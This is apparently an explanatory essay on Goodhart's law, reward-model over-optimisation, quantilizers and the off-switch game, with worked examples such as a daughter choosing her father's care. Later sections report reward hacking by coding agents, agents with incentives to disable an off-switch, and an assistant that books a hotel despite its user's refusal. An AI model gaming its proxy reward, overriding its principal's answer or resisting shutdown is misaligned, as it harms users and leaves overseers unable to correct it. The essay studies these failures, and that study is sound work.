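The table compares two proxies by the average true quality of the answer the software keeps. The first proxy misjudges every answer, with errors that follow a bell curve and are typically as large as the differences in quality. The second is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, but a bug gives the remaining one an enormous bonus unrelated to its quality. These bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest bonus always scores highest.

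| Number of answers | Moderate error on every answer | Huge error on one answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10 or 100 answers, the second proxy is better, because usually none of the answers has the bug. With 10,000, about ten do, and the software keeps the one with the largest bonus. That answer is of average quality, so choosing at random would have worked just as well. If the bug mainly affected bad answers, choosing at random would have been better.

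El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when each of these things happens. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They treat the score as the true goal plus an error, and look at what happens to the goal as we keep only the very highest scores. When the error is independent of the goal, the answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer:

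- If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, choosing higher scores keeps improving the goal.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential curve, the goal improves for a while and then stays level.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, under which very large errors are much less rare, the goal improves at first and then falls back to where it would have been without any selection.

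We can't tell which case we are in from the correlation between score and goal. Suppose it is 0.99, which most people would consider excellent. With bell curves, the score stays useful until we are choosing roughly the top one in 50 billion. With a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that being more selective than the top 14% can be counterproductive. To choose the top 1% safely, we would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

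They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user who becomes hooked on whatever they have seen. The score used to pick the algorithm underestimates this effect, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction is 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best gives a satisfaction of 56,539, while the one with the highest score gives 986.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for training a language model against an imperfect reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward's errors are independent of true utility and have light tails, relaxing this penalty can raise true utility without limit, provided true utility is unbounded. If the errors have heavy tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential curve, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost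 no penalty but are no more useful than the original model.

Light tails are not always safe, however. Errors may be larger for some outcomes than for others, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when they depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves, with variances *a* for the goal and *b* for the error and a covariance of *c*, the average goal among outcomes with a score of *m* is

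$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

They show that higher scores still lead to better outcomes when the goal varies more than the error. But higher scores can lead to worse outcomes when the error varies more and tends to be high when the goal is low. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average, even though there are no heavy tails. In another of their examples, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is close to its minimum of zero. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to that minimum.

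Knowing the error's mean and variance isn't enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance whatever the value of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As we select outcomes with higher scores, the average value of the goal among them falls without limit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. We can't write down the true goal, so we can't know the tail of the proxy's error, and that error can grow in any of the many ways the proxy doesn't constrain. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy. We can learn something about how heavy it is by measuring what happens when people optimise real proxies.

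### Measurements on language models

Developers often train a *reward model*, a language model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and then use its scores to improve another model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far these scores can improve a model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human judgements are expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements of pairs of answers, used the proxies to choose answers, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

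One method was to write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the answers from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks when *d* is α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held for up to 60,000.

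Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data had higher gold scores, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Bell-curve noise would have made the gains smaller but couldn't have reversed them. Gao and colleagues think the decline happened mainly because selection led to answers unlike those they had trained the proxy on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

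This experiment is strong evidence that over-optimisation happens with learned utility functions, but it understates the problem in one respect. The gold model only imitates human judgement, so the experiment does not measure any gap between the gold scores and what people would want on reflection.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different formula, $R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits newer methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. That study used the language model GPT-4 as the judge.

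True reward doesn't always decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. It also describes a 2025 finding by Khalaf and colleagues that true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The tails in real reward models may also be fairly light. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts, and most of the results resembled a bell curve. When they searched for texts with unusually high scores, the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above average, and a language model would almost never have written it. This is reassuring for those two models, but the tests measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors. Some of the theorems also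 require the errors to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are not.

More human feedback raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. The peak followed

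$$a+b\sqrt{\log M},$$

which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. If this trend continued, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, and the figure would then be 150 million.

Their explanation is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about any others. If the values of the answers are independent draws from a bell curve, nobody can expect to do better than the best of 2*M* draws, whose expected value grows only as the square root of the logarithm of *M*. Marklund and colleagues make the same independence assumption, so it's notable that the formula fits real reward models so well. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A designer who has only the proxy can see its score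 rising but can't tell when the true score starts to fall.

If selection keeps only the best-looking answers, a proxy's errors about mediocre ones hardly matter. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that a proxy's accuracy among the best answers governs the result of training, so a designer who can collect only a limited number of human judgements should collect many of them on answers that already look excellent.

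Measurements on coding agents, which write and improve programs over many steps, are less encouraging. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the proxy score rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another. The gap between the proxy and the real result grew as the agents took more steps, probably because the early steps found most of the real improvements. Having the agents review their own work narrowed the gap on the first set of tasks, but only under particular settings. Most of this is wasted effort rather than harm, since a program that didn't get faster is usually no worse than before.

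## What to do when the calculation and the judgement disagree

Anyone who uses expected-utility calculations will eventually get a recommendation they think is wrong. The calculation may contain a wrong number, or the person may be frightened, tired or stuck on a first impression, so neither the calculation nor the person's judgement should automatically override the other.

The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips thought this unease was useful. In *A Theory of Requisite Decision Models* (1984), he describes analysts and clients who build a model together and then ask why its results feel wrong. Sometimes they correct the model, and sometimes the clients change their minds. Phillips calls a model *requisite* when it is good enough for the decision at hand, even if it is inaccurate about things that wouldn't change the decision. People can tell a model has reached this point when working with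 it no longer gives anyone a new insight.

When the calculation and the judgement disagree, we can revise the judgement, the description of the outcomes, the prior or the utility function. This resembles what John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust general principles and particular judgements to each other until they agree. If no revision works, we can stop maximising expected utility.

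### A house or a care home

Suppose a woman is deciding where her father should live after a bad fall. He can stay in his own house, with a carer who visits every day, or move into a care home. She rates the coming year on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No serious fall | Serious fall | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own house | 80 (probability 0.7) | 20 (probability 0.3) | 62 |
| Care home | 75 (probability 0.9) | 15 (probability 0.1) | 69 |

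The calculation favours the care home, but she still thinks he should stay.

She checks the facts and the arithmetic first, because mistakes there are the easiest to fix. The 30% came from a study of people who live alone without help. His doctor thinks 20% is more realistic with a daily carer. Correcting this error raises the house's score to 68, but the care home still leads by a point.

Next she looks for the source of the disagreement. Each possible fault would also affect her answer to some other question, so she can test for it.

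| Possible fault | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her judgement | Does a day at the care home change her mind? | No, though it is nicer than she expected. |
| The description of the outcomes | Would she feel differently if the move had been her father's idea? | No, he is content with either. |
| The prior | Would she want him to move if the chance of a fall at home were 25%? | No. |
| The utility function | Would a flat with the same risk but no garden be just as good? | No, he spends most of the day in the garden. |

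She would keep him at home even if the risk were higher than the doctor estimates, so her reason can't be a belief that he is safer than the doctor thinks. Her judgement differs from the calculation because the utility function leaves out the garden.

Let *g* be what the garden adds to a year without a serious fall. The house now scores 68 + 0.8*g*, which beats the care home's 69 if *g* is above 1.25. But so far she has looked for omissions only in the option she favours. The care home offers company at meals, which she thinks is worth 5 points in a year without a serious fall. That raises the care home's score to 73.5, and the house wins only if *g* is above 6.9.

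Her answer about the 25% risk requires an even higher *g*. At that risk the house scores 65 + 0.75*g*, so *g* must be above 11.3. But if *g* were 12, a house with a garden and a 20% chance of a fall would be as good as a house with no garden and a 4% chance. That comparison makes 12 seem too high to her. She settles on 8, which means the garden would justify raising the risk from about 9% to 20%. The house then wins by 74.4 to 73.5, but she has to withdraw her answer about the 25% risk, because a *g* of 8 implies that her father should move if the risk rises above 21%.

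This model is probably requisite. Any *g* of 7 or more leads to the same choice, so she doesn't need to measure it precisely. But the risk of a fall is close to the break-even point, so she should have his balance tested again in a few months.

She added the garden to the calculation only after a different choice, between the house and the flat, had shown that it mattered to her. Without the rule that a factor must first be shown to matter in a different choice, people could give a few extra points to whichever option they liked, and the calculation would never correct them.

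Sometimes none of these repairs works. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Rhoda does, and stands by this after seeing its drawbacks, should use Rhoda's rule instead. Someone who can't rank two options, even when one is slightly improved, needs a tool that presents both and leaves the choice open.

### When to stop refining

Reflection takes time, so we need to know when it is worthwhile. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under fairly general conditions. They model refinement as splitting an option *A* into two more specific versions, with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ that the person doesn't know yet. If *q* is the probability of the first version given *A*, the theorem assumes that

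$$U(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big],$$

so the person doesn't expect closer thought to make *A* look better or worse on average. It also assumes that *A* is currently the best option and that its two versions might differ in value. After refining, the person can choose the better version instead of accepting the average.

For example, the daughter's plan doesn't yet specify whether her father should sleep upstairs or downstairs. Suppose she expects one arrangement to be 3 points better than her current estimate of 74.4 and the other to be 3 points worse, but hasn't worked out which. Thinking it through is worth up to 3 points of effort, because it lets her choose the arrangement worth 77.4. If the next two refinements would gain 1 point and 0.3 points, and each refinement takes half a point of effort, she should decide where he sleeps, make the 1-point refinement, and stop there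 because the next gain is smaller than the effort. London and Mohseni prove that this rule is optimal when the gains keep shrinking towards zero.

She gains here because she can choose between the two arrangements. If she couldn't decide where her father slept, distinguishing them would leave her with the same average. The first assumption also excludes people who suspect they are infatuated with an option and will like it less after thinking about it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, though they may have the most reason to reflect.

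Refining can also remove a conflict between two values. The house gives the father more independence, but the care home is safer. If he learns that the care home has a flat in its grounds with a private garden and an alarm, the flat may be better on both counts, so nobody has to decide how much safety independence is worth. London and Mohseni show that the chance of such a discovery is positive whenever the person's uncertainty allows for one. The same can happen between people. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

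### Repairing a proxy

The daughter could question one recommendation before acting on it. When software makes thousands of choices from a simplified utility function, people rarely check each one that carefully, so we might prefer a general remedy.

One suggestion is to obey the axioms instead of writing a utility function, since some utility function will then fit our preferences anyway. Neth replies that the axioms don't make anyone's aims good, since a machine that satisfies them could still kill everyone. Checking for cycles and dominated choices is still useful to someone whose aims are already good. We could tell the machine to obey the axioms and also learn our preferences, but this is no easier than writing down our utility function, because someone who knew all our preferences between gambles could work the function out.

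Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much true utility we gain by spending slightly more on each feature:

$$\text{sensitivity of feature } i=\frac{\partial u/\partial s_i}{\partial c/\partial s_i}.$$

The proxy counts only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the maximiser holds the other features constant. The proxy changes as the sensitivities change.

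Take their website with four goals, where true utility is the sum of the goals and their squares can't add up to more than 100. More of a goal costs less when its level is low, so the lowest goal has the highest sensitivity. Suppose each round maximises the sum of two goals:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
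| After trading revenue for well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| After trading revenue for quality | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| After trading well-being for diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Optimising three incomplete proxies in turn reaches the best possible state. But if we had ignored quality and diversity in the first round instead of holding them at 4, both would have fallen to zero and true utility to 14.1. Neth objects that we usually adopt a proxy because we can't measure some of the features. Someone who could measure every feature, and how much each one matters in every state, could use the true utility function instead. In this example it would be enough to know which goals have the highest and lowest sensitivity, and people may be able to judge that without exact numbers. But they still couldn't hold a feature constant if they couldn't observe it.

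Neth finds it more plausible to build the best proxy we can, watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop optimising the proxy when they get worse. We then need to know only the direction of change, but we have to notice a fall in time. In the example of happiness and beauty, true utility rises from 6 to 6.64, then falls to 6, 5.17 and 4.25. If each report arrives one step late, we first see a fall when true utility is already 5.17, below where we started. We also have to know what caused the fall. A natural disaster can make life worse while the proxy is still helping, and good luck can hide the damage a bad proxy does. Stopping may also be hard, because institutions may have legal reasons to carry on and an AI system might resist being switched off.

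### Choosing well without maximising

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed limiting from the start how strongly software optimises. A *quantilizer* begins with the options people ordinarily choose and how often they choose each one. It ranks these options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how often people choose it.

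If people ordinarily choose option *a* with probability $\gamma(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$. So if *h(a)* is the harm that *a* causes, and is never negative, then

$$\text{expected harm}\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,h(a)=\frac1q\times\text{expected harm of ordinary choice}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the proxy at all, so it holds however badly the proxy misjudges the options.

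We can try this on the railway junction from the previous section, where the proxy wrongly gives a crash the highest score. Suppose human signallers cause a crash 1% of the time and choose each of the three safe results 33% of the time. Their average true utility is 0.66. If *q* is 0.34, the quantilizer keeps the crash and the result in which both trains go straight. It causes a crash 2.9% of the time, and average true utility rises to 0.87. But if *q* is 0.01, it keeps only the crash, so it causes one every time.

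The guarantee is relative to ordinary behaviour, and it covers one choice at a time. If people cause some disaster once in 100,000 choices, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% may cause it once in 1,000. Software that makes 1,000 choices a day could cause one disaster a day. In long plans, the increases can multiply across steps. If the quantilizer picks each of ten steps from the best tenth, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. Applying the rule once to the whole plan avoids this, but then we need to know which whole plans people ordinarily follow.

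Marklund and colleagues, who found that weakly maximising a suitable proxy beats acting in ignorance, study a gentler form of restraint. Their agent chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat u]-D(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where *û* is the proxy, $P_0$ is the distribution it starts from, *D* measures how far *P* has moved from $P_0$, and λ is the strength of optimisation. The solution multiplies each option's starting probability by $e^{\lambda\hat u}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Marklund and colleagues start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the designer's wishes or the environment. If we start from the signallers' habits instead, the junction gives these results:

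| Strength λ | Chance of a crash | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |

Moderate optimisation yields more true utility than either extreme, even though the proxy is wrong about crashes. But we found the best strength by looking at true utility, which the designer can't do. A bad proxy may also do harm at any strength. If the signallers had chosen all four results equally often, the proxy and true utility would have been slightly negatively correlated, so even weak optimisation would have lowered true utility.

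The penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version works in a similar way, and so does stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such methods also limit how useful the systems can be, and suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want while it works.

### Keeping the utility function uncertain

Such an agent has a prior over utility functions, which assigns a probability to each candidate $U_i$. It chooses the act with the highest

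$$\sum_i P(U_i)\,EU_i(A).$$

An agent that is uncertain about a person's values can still maximise expected utility by treating those values as one more unknown. Its candidate utility functions need a common scale, because multiplying one of them by ten gives it ten times the influence. If the agent never learned more about the person, it would maximise the average of the candidates, but its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask the person what they prefer.

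*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is the original version of this argument. A robot can act, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is certain of its goal, it has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. If it is uncertain and treats the human's decision as evidence about the goal, it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an assistant that can book an expensive hotel for Alice, do nothing, or propose the hotel and let her decide. Doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel's utility to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In general, if *U* is the utility of the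 hotel and Alice always answers correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

so asking is never worse than deciding without her. It is strictly better whenever she might want the hotel and might not.

### When the answer may be wrong

People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves. Suppose the assistant is more confident, and thinks the utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

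$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\,\varepsilon.$$

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and the assistant then books without asking. Neth points out that the assistant may also ask Alice and then not obey her. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, the assistant still assigns a 16% chance to her liking the hotel. Booking is then worth 2.8 on average, so the assistant would book despite her answer.

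The less confident assistant, with the range from −40 to 60, would still ask Alice as long as her answers were wrong less than about 31% of the time. So whether the assistant asks depends heavily on its prior. Neth thinks this defeats the purpose, which was to avoid having to specify Alice's values correctly, because specifying the right prior over them may be just as hard. Ignoring a mistaken "no" can be sensible for a hotel, but it is much more worrying if the plan is permanent, such as stopping climate change in a way that turns the sky orange.

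The assistant may even avoid learning. Earlier sections described choosers who turn down free information because they give extra weight to bad outcomes or use several priors at once. Neth adds that an assistant may have reason to avoid information if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Some doubt would be reasonable, since exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation.

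Being certain about Alice's values makes things worse. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that an assistant with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. Such an assistant believes it already knows the right choice, so asking only adds a chance that the person will choose wrongly. If asking also reduces utility, the assistant won't defer even to someone who never errs. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems should represent their uncertainty, even if only approximately. Neth's example shows that representing uncertainty is necessary but not always sufficient.

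### Telling preferences from mistakes

An assistant that hears "no" has to decide whether Alice dislikes the hotel or made a mistake. Watching more of her behaviour may not settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Suppose the father from the earlier example refuses to use his walking frame. Any of these pairs would explain it:

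| What he wants | How he decides what to do |
|---|---|
| To look independent, even at some risk | He weighs the options correctly |
| To avoid falls without needless bother | He underestimates the risk |
| Nothing in particular | He leaves the frame in the hall whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | He does what he wants most at that moment |
| To fall and be bothered | He underestimates the risk and acts against his own aims |

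For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. More observation doesn't help identify a person's reward function, since the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

We can't rely on simplicity to pick out the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the reward function and the planner. Every such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The third and fourth explanations need little more than that, so no other explanation can be much shorter. The fifth differs from the second only by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether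 the father wants to avoid falls or to have them.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because the choice of language matters, as it does with universal priors. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would accept is longer than the silly ones, because it has to record the size of each bias in each situation.

People still judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. An assistant would need some of them too. The daughter's procedure, for example, assumed that what she says after seeing what her numbers imply is better evidence of her preferences than what she said before.

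That seems sensible, but it doesn't always lead to one answer. People's views of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard reflective equilibrium as underdefined and disputed. The procedure would have allowed the daughter to keep her answer about the 25% risk and value the garden at 12. Weak assumptions can still rule out a lot. If we assume only that people would rather not be hurt for nothing, we can conclude that the father doesn't want to fall.

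### When people cannot choose

The people whose judgements train a reward model usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that forcing such choices makes a person look irrational to the assistant, because the person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow.

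If the woman who can't choose between the army and the church is forced to choose many times, she may pick each about half the time, and a small raise in army pay may not change this. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that the army with the raise, the army without it and the church are all about equally good. But she always picks the army with the raise over the army without it. The assistant can reconcile these answers only by treating some of them as errors, and it has less reason to ask her what she prefers if it thinks her answers are unreliable.

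Benavoli and colleagues would let people say they can't choose, and have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. In their demonstration, a simulated person with two utility functions made 100 choices among 60 options. From these choices, a program recovered both functions, apart from differences that don't affect the choices. In their earlier paper, Benavoli and colleagues expected an assistant to defer more often if it had to learn several functions, because it would be less certain about them. But deferring doesn't help the woman if she can't answer. The assistant would do better to look for a third career she likes more than either.
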